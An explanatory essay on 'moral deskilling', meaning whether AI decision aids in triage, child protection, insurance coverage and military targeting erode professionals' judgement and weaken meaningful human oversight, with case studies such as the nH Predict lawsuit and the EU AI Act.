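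Researchers first need dilemmas that bring out those priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a set of triage scenarios, often with no right answer, based partly on interviews with triage experts. Most answer choices reflect a high or low level of one attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, and the thief's injuries are worse. An ordinary language model chooses to treat the thief first. When instructed to value moral desert highly, it chooses the other person, on the grounds that he has more "moral merit".

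In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each person's tendency to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour members of their own unit, protect their own safety, and leave current patients to search for others. Participants then saw decisions by several AI systems, some matched to their own tendencies and some not, and rated how much they trusted each system.

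Participants trusted systems only slightly more when the systems' decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a matched system and an unmatched baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. These results are compatible because a forced choice can reveal even a small preference.

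A matched aid would be less likely to draw a medic away from her priorities, but it might make her less likely to question them. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, cite research by Rosenbacke and colleagues that when an AI agrees with a clinician's mistaken first assessment, the clinician tends to accept the agreement uncritically. This produces errors in an estimated 5 to 30 percent of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Similarly, the child-protection teams in Douglas County never questioned a score that supported their decision. An aid designed to agree with its user about values would give her that kind of confirmation all the time.

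Some priorities also deserve to be questioned. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic who treats her own unit before others with worse wounds would break that rule, and an AI matched to her priorities would help her break it faster. When the injuries are equally serious, the rule doesn't determine who should be treated first, and matching is easier to defend.

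The results so far concern trust and delegation. They don't show whether working with a matched or mismatched AI changes how medics later decide on their own, and no published experiment seems to have tested this for triage dilemmas. But the programme has probably built a good instrument for such a test. McVay and colleagues found that their written assessment predicted how people behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality emergency, including whom they treated and evacuated first. Medics could take the same assessment before and after working with a mismatched system for several months.

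Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, medics reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The trials can therefore show whether people trust someone who shares their priorities, but not how they feel about trusting a machine. Dstl's announcement in March 2026 gave no results.

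The American programme is moving further from decision aids. Its second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions to AI with no human in the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors. Medics who delegate in this way would make none of the decisions, so Vallor's practice argument would apply to them in full, even if the AI faithfully copied their values at the start.

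### How much of the medical literature rests on data?

Several recent papers warn that AI will make clinicians less sensitive to ethical matters. Natali, Marconi and colleagues did the most systematic search, in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025). They ended up with 22 papers on deskilling and medical AI, four of which bring up the loss of moral skill. Three of the four are interview studies, about diagnosing rare diseases, caring for older people and radiology. The fourth is a conceptual paper by Leslye Denisse Dias Duran, who is also an author of the review. None of the four tested anyone's moral judgement, and none was about triage.

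The interviews are still useful because they suggest how harm could happen. In the study of rare diseases, people expected AI to make diagnosis depend less on clinical judgement, which might leave clinicians less able to recognise a biased algorithm. But the interviews rely on self-report, and people may not notice when a machine influences them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which misleading advice was linked to nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them.

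Natali and colleagues describe most existing accounts of deskilling as speculative or scattered across disciplines, and they acknowledge that AI may also help clinicians develop skills.

Later papers have repeated the claim without adding much evidence. El Tarhouny and Farghaly's short passage on moral deskilling relies on Dias Duran's conceptual paper. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, extends the worry to psychologists, partly by extrapolating from medicine, and treats the Polish colonoscopy study as the clearest real-world demonstration of deskilling. None of these papers reports a test of clinicians' moral judgement before and after using an aid, so the growing number of papers makes support for moral deskilling in medicine look stronger than it is.

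*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) sorts existing accounts of deskilling, including one by Heudel and colleagues that separates moral deskilling from technical, cognitive, social and "semiotic" kinds. Germenis adds a different problem, which arises when precision medicine regroups patients by their genes or predicted risks. A doctor may keep all her skills and still find that they no longer fit the categories she works with. Like Hovd's argument about armies, this describes a real difficulty, but the doctor would show no decline if tested on her old tasks.

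Omeljančiuk and colleagues offer no new data either, but they clarify which part of a clinician's judgement is at stake. They take three questions from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI increasingly helps with the first two. They think the third requires practical wisdom because it also depends on what the patient values and how she lives. But they also argue that a clinician who refuses a tool shown to reduce errors, without a good reason, is failing in her duty.

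This seems right, and it implies that a test of diagnostic accuracy would miss moral deskilling. A doctor might answer the first two questions better with an aid but ask the third less often.

### Nursing-home care by forecast

The best-documented case of clinicians getting into trouble for continuing to ask what should be done involves a tool that predicts nursing-home stays. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home, the plan decides how long to keep paying. Many plans have used nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

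Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the algorithm for the medical news site STAT, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million people, and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when her notes recorded extreme pain and she couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

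NaviHealth told STAT that it used the tool only as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to decide coverage. Such a guide has a legitimate use, because for decades some nursing homes had made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many people are better off at home.

But a forecast works poorly as a deadline, because even a perfect estimate of the average stay will be too short for many patients, since some recover more slowly than others like them. The algorithm can also miss decisive facts. In an example from Janhonen and colleagues, an algorithm might send a patient home for physiotherapy although she can't walk on level ground and has stairs at her front door and on the way to her bedroom.

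According to the STAT team's *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), naviHealth then made the forecast a target, aiming to keep stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who did not follow the predictions closely risked losing their jobs. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, dates the target to 2023.

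By a rough calculation, this left little room for longer stays. Suppose a care coordinator has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 15 days each, or 1,500 days in total. If the target applied to that total, her patients could together stay only 15 days longer than predicted. Dolores Millam, another patient in STAT's reports, had a broken leg and a predicted stay of 15 days. She stayed almost three months, and a judge ruled that her insurer should pay for all of it. One patient like her would use up the coordinator's allowance more than four times over, and the coordinator could make up the difference only by sending other patients home early.

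### Distress as a sign of judgement

In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term "moral distress" for what nurses felt when they knew the right thing to do but their institutions made it nearly impossible. NaviHealth's staff seem to have been in this position. In 2021, before the reported target, employees complained internally that managers were blocking their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, and one wrote that it was "still happening" (STAT, 2023). Several of the patients needed daily infusions to treat infections.

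To be distressed by such a case, an employee has to notice that the patient is still ill, judge that ending the payment would wrong the patient, and recognise their own part in it. An employee who had lost the skill of noticing would probably have closed the file without concern. One who had adopted the algorithm's priorities would have thought the decision correct, and one who had disengaged would have felt that it was not their responsibility. The distress of the employees who complained is therefore evidence against all three possibilities in their case.

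The complaints are weaker evidence about colleagues who kept quiet, as with the Israeli reservists who spoke out. Those colleagues may have feared for their jobs or stopped seeing a problem. The complaints also concerned fairly obvious cases, such as a patient on a daily infusion. It is easier to overlook a patient who is terrified of going home to an empty flat. People can also be distressed by a decision that was right, as a nurse may be when she has to treat one patient before another.

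Distress among staff may not last, either. Those who can't bear the work tend to leave, and if the company replaces them with recruits who have only ever followed the forecast, complaints could stop even though patients fare no better.

### Pressure or changed values?

A coordinator who ends payment on the 17th day because she fears for her job leaves the same record as one who sincerely believes that 17 days is enough. One way to separate them is to imagine that she extends a stay if

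*wN* > *C* + *P*

where *N* is how much the patient needs the extra days, *w* is the weight she gives to that need, *C* is the cost to the plan and *P* is the risk to herself. Pressure raises *P*, while a change of values lowers *w*. Either one leads to fewer extensions.

As with the targeting officers, the difference should appear once the pressure, *P*, falls to zero. Only a coordinator whose values had changed would go on ending payments as before. Researchers could also ask former employees, who have nothing left to fear, to judge old files. Former employees are probably more critical than those who stayed, so the researchers would need to compare them with people who left similar jobs at insurers without such a tool.

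The public evidence fits pressure from management much better than moral deskilling. Staff tried to depart from the forecast, managers stopped them, and the company reportedly threatened their jobs. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But a new contractor, a new algorithm and new management arrived together, so we can't tell from the figure which of them caused the increase. Nor is the increase evidence that clinicians came to care less about their patients.

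If a hospital began to rank its emergency triage nurses by how closely they followed a tool, their decisions could move toward the tool's objective within weeks without any change in their values.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. His plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until his death. The judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal law takes precedence over them, but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), these two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its written statement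 that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and that the case therefore rests on a "faulty premise". In an order dated 9 March 2026, the court left that question for later and told the company to hand over records of its internal AI review board and documents on how the tool works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company does not have to hand over the source code.

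The case has moved slowly since then. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the families can represent other patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the families opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition*, 2026). The main dispute was still undecided in late September, when Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, summarised the case. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna faces one over a different system that allegedly let its doctors deny about one claim a second.

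Potter also explains the widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The families allege that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower, though it could still be high enough to have harmed a great many people.

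The performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors may be the most useful documents for studying moral deskilling. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce these records back to November 2017, before it started using the tool in July 2019. If denials rose sharply when managers began to punish departures from the forecast, pressure would be the likely cause. If denials rose gradually for years under unchanged rules, and fewer employees asked for exceptions, a change in the employees would become more plausible. Outsiders may never learn which happened, because companies often keep such records confidential and a settlement could end the case before a trial makes them public.

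## Can decision aids be built and used so that moral skill survives?

NaviHealth's staff could see what their patients needed, but redesigning the software would not have stopped managers from overruling them. Operators with more freedom might benefit from a better aid or a better way of using their current one. Philosophers and designers have proposed many remedies, such as asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the aid's output, or having them work regularly without the aid. Researchers have tested a few of these for their effects on accuracy and learning, but apparently none for effects on moral judgement. A remedy also has to fit the problem, since operators may lose a skill, never develop it, or keep it but stop using it or change their priorities.

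### The case for moral upskilling

In 2013, Vallor suggested that AI could draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of the battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their habits and past decisions fit norms of honour, courage and restraint. She called such improvements moral upskilling. In her later paper on wisdom, she wrote that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual improvement.

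An aid might also help by taking over technical work. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that losing technical skills may free people to get better at judgement. They suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. On that view, an officer who uses less of it to identify people has more left for deciding whether to attack them. That decision still needs judgement because software may correctly identify a lawful target but fail to detect a good reason to hold fire.

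This hope fits the Colorado teams that mentioned siblings and custody slightly more often when they had a score. But people don't automatically use the time they save to make better judgements. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found that when AI saved them time or gave them new information, it often deskilled them too. One recruiter's team ranked candidates badly after using an AI-written scoring guide that nobody had checked.

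Technical skill and judgement are also hard to separate. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewing the video sees that there is no weapon. The reviewer can catch this error only if they can still interpret the video.

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe how an aid could point out facts that people overlook. US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, after a bomb had killed one of their own. A later analysis of one minute of the incident found that the Marines had missed visual cues, such as a car riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. French and Lindsay imagine software that would report that the car appeared to be civilian and had no heavy load, and would remind the Marines of the rules on when to fire.

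Such alerts could save lives, but they might weaken the skill of noticing. In a flight-simulator experiment described by French and Lindsay, people with an automated aid noticed only 59 percent of the problems it did not report, while people without one noticed 97 percent. An officer who gets an alert for every school might similarly stop looking for things that trigger no alert, such as the queue outside a bakery.

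When feedback comes after a decision, the operator has to look at the case for herself first. A monthly summary could show a triage nurse that she now gives patients in severe pain a less urgent level than she did a year ago. Few other remedies address changed priorities so directly. But someone would have to choose which patterns count as a problem, and managers might use the summary to punish nurses who slow the department down.

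### Judging before seeing the aid's answer

Another remedy is to hide the aid's output until the operator has recorded her own judgement. She then practises the whole decision every time, which should slow the loss of skill and help trainees learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who decided first were less likely to follow wrong advice. The child-protection workers in Douglas County also judged first, and they held on to their views, sometimes when they should have reconsidered.

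Judging a case before seeing its score may do little to protect an operator's priorities, because years of seeing scores could change her first judgements too. But her employer could still detect the change from the records. If her first judgements depended more and more on the risk of removal, even in cases with the same stated facts, her employer could ask her why.

Requiring a first judgement before the tool answers is also a weak remedy for someone who no longer feels responsible. A nurse who knows that the tool's answer will appear a second later can enter any level she likes. Asking her to explain an occasional first judgement to a colleague might help, depending on what she is accountable for. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, note that in Skitka and colleagues' flight-simulator study, accountability reduced errors only when participants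 were accountable for overall performance or accuracy. A nurse who is accountable only for speed would probably not become more careful.

### Explanations that teach

Most explanations from decision aids list the reasons for a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which such explanations didn't reliably stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and sometimes made people more likely to accept them. Buçinca and colleagues think people learn little from these explanations because they don't address what the person misunderstood. They propose contrastive explanations, which compare the recommendation with what a person would probably have chosen. For example, if someone wants to lose weight and most people would suggest pilates, the aid explains why running is better than pilates for that goal.

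Their experiment is the best test of any remedy discussed here. The researchers analysed the answers of 628 people recruited online, who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals, abilities and preferences. Everyone did five cases alone, then 14 with one of several versions of the AI or none, then five more alone. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases. The results, adjusted for how well people did at the start, were:

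| | Correct during the 14 cases | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | about 30% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Judge first, then contrast with own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely human choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations (*d* = 0.35), and were about as accurate while using the AI. Those who judged first did not learn significantly more or less than either group. A recommendation can therefore teach people something, though many designers have worried that it only encourages copying.

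None of these versions made people better at rejecting wrong advice. One version contrasted the AI's choice with a likely human choice. When the AI was wrong, that human choice was even worse, so the comparison favoured the AI's mistake. Having people judge first didn't help either, perhaps because an explanation of why their own choice is inferior is persuasive. The final test also came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

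This method has a more serious problem when it is used for moral decisions. The correct answers came from a model of one expert's choices, and participants improved by learning to choose as the expert would. If a hospital used the triage tool's recommendation as the correct answer, nurses might learn the tool's priorities instead. A nurse who repeatedly reads that a patient belongs in level 4 rather than level 2, because pain doesn't predict admission, may become excellent at predicting admissions and care less about pain. Contrastive explanations are a promising way to maintain nurses' skill at estimating risk, but they could also make nurses adopt the tool's priorities faster.

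Designers might be able to avoid this. Buçinca and colleagues' software could also list the ways the human choice was better than the AI's. A triage tool built like this could show the nurse that level 2 would spare the patient two hours of severe pain, and leave her to decide whether that matters more. The tool would have to record pain even though its objective doesn't include it.

### Questions and warnings

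A reflection machine is software that asks the operator questions about a recommendation, such as why the aid might have made it, what else could explain the facts, or what is unusual about this patient. Jovchevski and colleagues think operators are less likely to defer to a reflection machine than to an ordinary aid, since it gives them no answer to accept. It should therefore suit operators who still have the skill but have stopped using it. It seems less useful for a trainee who has never learned what a good answer to its questions would be.

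Questions can steer people too. Research cited by Green and Chen found that prompting people to think about risk can make them less willing to take risks, so an aid whose questions are mostly about danger could strengthen a shift toward the objective. To protect other priorities, its questions would have to cover those as well, for example what a visit would do to a family if the allegation were false.

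Operators may also come to depend on the questions. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe a study in which AI prompts helped students write specific and relevant comments on each other's work. After the researchers removed the prompts, the comments became shorter and more generic. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that operators may come to answer the questions as a formality, so they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the operator wrote. They also warn that the operator and the software may gradually adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging. They argue for reflection machines but report no experiment of their own.

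A defeater is a reason to doubt a recommendation, and an aid can display one alongside its output. Some defeaters cast doubt on the aid's reliability in a particular case, such as a warning that the patient is very unlike anyone in the data used to build the aid. Others support a different conclusion. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. Its prediction can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so a warning that some prescriptions came from a vet would give good reason to doubt a high score.

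These warnings mostly concern whether the aid has its facts right. They should make operators more alert to errors and may preserve some skill in checking, but an operator can check a score perfectly and still give it too much weight. A warning about what the score leaves out might do more to protect her priorities. In Colorado, for example, the screen could state next to every score that the model had not used the current allegation. Nobody seems to have tested whether people weigh what a model's objective leaves out differently when they are reminded of it.

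Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that operators will ignore warnings if an aid shows too many. Even a good warning is of little use to someone who might be punished for acting on it. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences, which is the kind of institutional problem Hovd stresses.

### Options without a ranking

An aid could also offer several options without ranking them. French and Lindsay propose a military version that always lists several possible courses of action, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. They fear that nobody would question a single option. In 1988, the radar system of the American warship *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. None of the 18 people in the command crew disagreed, although the plane was broadcasting civilian signals. The crew shot it down, killing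 all 290 people on board.

Choosing from a list preserves some practice in weighing options and may help operators feel responsible. The drone experiment with greyed-out options supports French and Lindsay's minimum of two, but it measured how responsible people felt for a crashed drone, so it is only indirect evidence about moral judgement.

Lists of options have two weaknesses. The operator gets no practice in thinking of options, which is often the most important part of a moral decision. A commander who has never had to think of waiting until a man leaves his family's house may not notice when the list leaves that option out. The options can also all reflect the same objective. If delivery software lists the ten shortest routes, the planner can choose any of them and the driver still won't have time for lunch. An aid would have to generate some options by other criteria, such as the least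 harm to civilians, and show all the options in random order so that the operator doesn't treat the first as a recommendation.

### Working without the aid

Regular work without the aid is the most obvious remedy for decay. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes decay as the simplest kind of deskilling to treat in principle, because one can bring back the practice that the AI displaced, and the easiest to notice, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Decay in moral skill is harder to notice, because employers hardly ever assess it.

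French and Lindsay point to the US Naval Academy, which dropped its required course on navigating by the stars and later brought it back. Officers needed the skill in case satellite navigation failed, and to recognise when it gave a wrong position. Similarly, a social worker who still judges some families without a score is more likely to notice when a score makes no sense. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, want officers to practise planning both with and without AI, and to train specifically against relying on it too much.

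Buijsman and colleagues also recommend regular independent work, but know of no evidence on whether it helps people who use AI. They think it matters most for learners, as when children learn arithmetic before they get calculators. New triage nurses could spend their first year without ranked lists. Experienced nurses could take turns working unaided for a few months at a time. The others could then compare their own judgements with those of colleagues who had recently worked unaided.

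Practice without the aid may not undo changes in a person's priorities. A nurse who has come to think of urgency as the chance of admission can keep thinking that way on unaided shifts and simply estimate the chance herself. She may not notice the change. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a biased AI. Many adopted its opinion, but only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30 percent when it didn't. Discussing cases with someone who has never used the aid seems more likely to reveal such a change than working alone.

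Working without an aid can also make decisions worse, and how much worse depends on the aid. In Nover and colleagues' study, the model beat nurses at predicting admissions by about four percentage points. If nurses with the tool did as well as the model and worked without it on one shift in ten, a department with 200 patients a day would make less than one extra wrong prediction a day. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the score seems to have prevented serious injuries to children. If teams went without it in a tenth of cases so that workers could practise, children might lose about a tenth of that benefit.

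Simulation avoids this drawback. Vallor thinks it "highly questionable" that simulators could provide the moral gravity and richness of detail that produce real virtue. Her doubt is convincing for soldiers on patrol, who have to judge while frightened and exhausted, but less so for people who work at a desk. A social worker who screens reports never meets the family at that stage, so an old case file used for practice can contain nearly everything a current one does. But she knows that no child will suffer if she gets the old case wrong, and this may matter a lot for operators who have stopped caring about the outcome. On the other hand, she can find out what happened to the family, which many operators never learn about their real cases.

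Buijsman and colleagues also suggest giving people and software separate jobs. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and women went for further tests if either flagged them. This detected more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising as before. The same rule would be harder to defend in child protection because it would send an investigator whenever the team was worried or the score was high, and an unnecessary visit can do a family real harm. An office could instead have a second team review cases where the first team and the score disagree, which would keep workers practising without automatically increasing visits.

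### What friction costs

Most of these remedies work by deliberately slowing the operator down. Thirty seconds of questions for each of 200 patients a day would take 100 minutes of nurses' time, while other patients waited. Ringquist and Thompson mention a goal from 2025 of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A team of 20 splitting them would have 72 seconds for each, which leaves little time for reflection. An army that wants its officers to reflect would have to give up some of the speed it bought the software for.

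People also tend to dislike friction. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who judged first felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast straight away. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so complaints from staff are a poor guide to whether a remedy works. But an employer can't ignore that staff will find ways around a remedy they hate.

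Employers can make things worse by requiring extra work only for overrides. If a nurse has to write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, she will accept more recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that such rules make the aid's output the standard against which people must defend their own judgement. Asking for a short reason for either choice would be fairer, and would sometimes make her think about a recommendation she was about to accept.

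It is also unclear who would pay for any of this. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues studied came with more visits and a higher operating margin, which are easy to show to a hospital's board. Nobody measures whether nurses still notice a frightened patient. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, warned that market and cultural forces were not pushing technology towards moral upskilling. In 2013 she proposed automating only decisions that people consistently get terribly wrong, and leaving soldiers plenty of practice in the rest. That would protect moral skill better than any change to the screen, but few buyers of decision aids would accept it.

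A less time-consuming compromise is to ask for the operator's judgement first in a random tenth of cases. At 30 seconds each, this would take the emergency department ten minutes a day, and nobody would lose the benefit of the tool. It would also produce a record of how nurses judge before they see the tool's answer. Nobody knows whether one case in ten is enough practice to maintain a skill, but a hospital group could find out by trying different shares of cases in different departments.

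## What follows for human oversight of AI systems?

Hospitals, courts and armies that use decision aids usually assure the public that a human checks the machine's recommendations. This check is worth little unless the human has her own idea of a good decision to compare them with. If years of working with an aid bring her idea closer to the aid's objective, she will notice fewer of its mistakes, and her growing agreement with it will look like a sign that the system is working well.

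### A check needs its own standard

Human oversight is an arrangement in which people monitor a system and can correct or stop it. The argument that decision aids can undermine it has four steps:

1. Overseers are there partly to catch cases where the system's objective leaves out something that matters.
2. The system's output cannot reveal these cases, because by its own measure nothing has gone wrong. The overseer needs a standard that does not come from the system.
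3. Working with the system may move her standard toward its objective.
4. If it does, she will miss more of these cases, even if she is as good as ever at spotting other mistakes.

People who learn to judge cases with an aid may notice when it malfunctions but miss its consistent errors, because their own judgment has been shaped by it. A call worker may catch a score that a technical fault has distorted, as workers in Allegheny County did, and still overlook a consideration that no score has ever included. Vallor's argument about supervisors concerns people who lack practice, but this argument could apply even to someone who has judged thousands of cases, if she judged them all with the aid.

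The first two steps are hard to dispute. Buijsman and colleagues point out that most tools give some sign when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan, but AI systems rarely give such signs. Even a perfect malfunction warning wouldn't alert users to an omitted value, because a triage tool that gives an agonising kidney stone low priority is working as designed.

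The third step is the weak one, because the evidence that aids change professionals' priorities is mixed and nobody has shown that such a change lasts. But oversight can also fail because the overseer has lost skill or confidence. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, in which auditors who had mostly worked with audit software did worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. They also cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. The auditors may have differed in other ways, and neither finding is about ethics. Still, an overseer who doubts herself may let a recommendation stand even when she sees what is wrong with it.

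### One thousand patients

An invented example shows how a decline in oversight could pass for an improvement. Suppose a triage tool ranks patients by their chance of needing a hospital bed. Out of 1,000 patients, it gives 50 too low a priority because they are in severe pain, which its objective leaves out. The other 950 recommendations are sound. Nurses can override any of them, and the tool makes the same mistakes in the third year as in the first:

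| | First year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations that nurses override | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sound recommendations that nurses override | 20 of 950 | 10 of 950 |
| Agreement with the tool | 95% | 98% |
| Errors of the tool that nurses leave uncorrected | 20 | 40 |
| All wrong decisions | 40 | 50 |

Agreement rises by three points while uncorrected errors double. The total number of wrong decisions rises less, from 40 to 50, because the nurses also wrongly override fewer correct recommendations. Following the tool without any nurse would also produce 50 wrong decisions, so on balance the nurses' overrides prevent ten wrong decisions in the first year and none in the third.

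The nurses might even seem more accurate in the third year than in the first if the hospital checks their decisions against later admissions. People with kidney stones mostly go home, so most of the 30 good overrides in the first year would count as mistakes. A manager might then reasonably conclude that the nurses had learned from the tool.

Nobody seems to have measured such a fall in a real hospital, and pressure or tiredness could produce the same figures as easily as changed priorities. An agreement rate of 98 percent is also compatible with excellent oversight. If the developers had included pain in the tool's objective and cut its errors from 50 to 20, nurses who caught all 20 and overrode nothing else would agree with the tool just as often and leave no errors uncorrected.

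### What laws and leaders promise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

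Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They worry that providers will meet their duty to make overseers aware of it by simply putting a notice in the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and accountability, but the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider. Automation bias would also be difficult to prove in court, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided.

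Knowing about automation bias protects people even less against a change in their priorities. A nurse who is wary of copying the tool will consult her own sense of urgency. If that sense has shifted, she will reach the tool's answer anyway and feel that she has checked it.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, so the others could still include a test of whether overseers keep catching errors.

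For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately. The requirement doesn't apply in policing or border control where the law considers it disproportionate. A second person helps only if she tends to miss different errors from the first. In the third year of the example, each nurse misses 40 of the 50 errors. Two nurses who missed errors independently would both miss 32 (0.8 × 0.8 × 50), but two whose standards had moved in the same way could both miss the same 40.

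The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, for which the assurances come from political leaders. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. It mentions no reply from Trump on this point. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that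 Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government has explained how human involvement would work. The Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval would meet a requirement for human involvement, since he took part in every decision he approved. Bessent's narrower wording might not require even that, because a strike on one house would probably not count as a major operation. An agreement to keep a human involved is still better than none, because it rules out launching a war by software alone. But it only guarantees that a human is present, which is much easier to verify than whether that person exercises judgement.

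### Green's critique and the replies

Green (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on promises of human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiment with Chen, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that humans keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

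An agency can get around the ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Exercising discretion involves more than clicking a button, but Green thinks people tend to do it badly. Police in London judged the matches from a face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. None of the policies Green reviews defines "meaningful" oversight. Most expect the overseer to understand the system and weigh all relevant factors, but he finds little evidence that explanations or training make people do this reliably.

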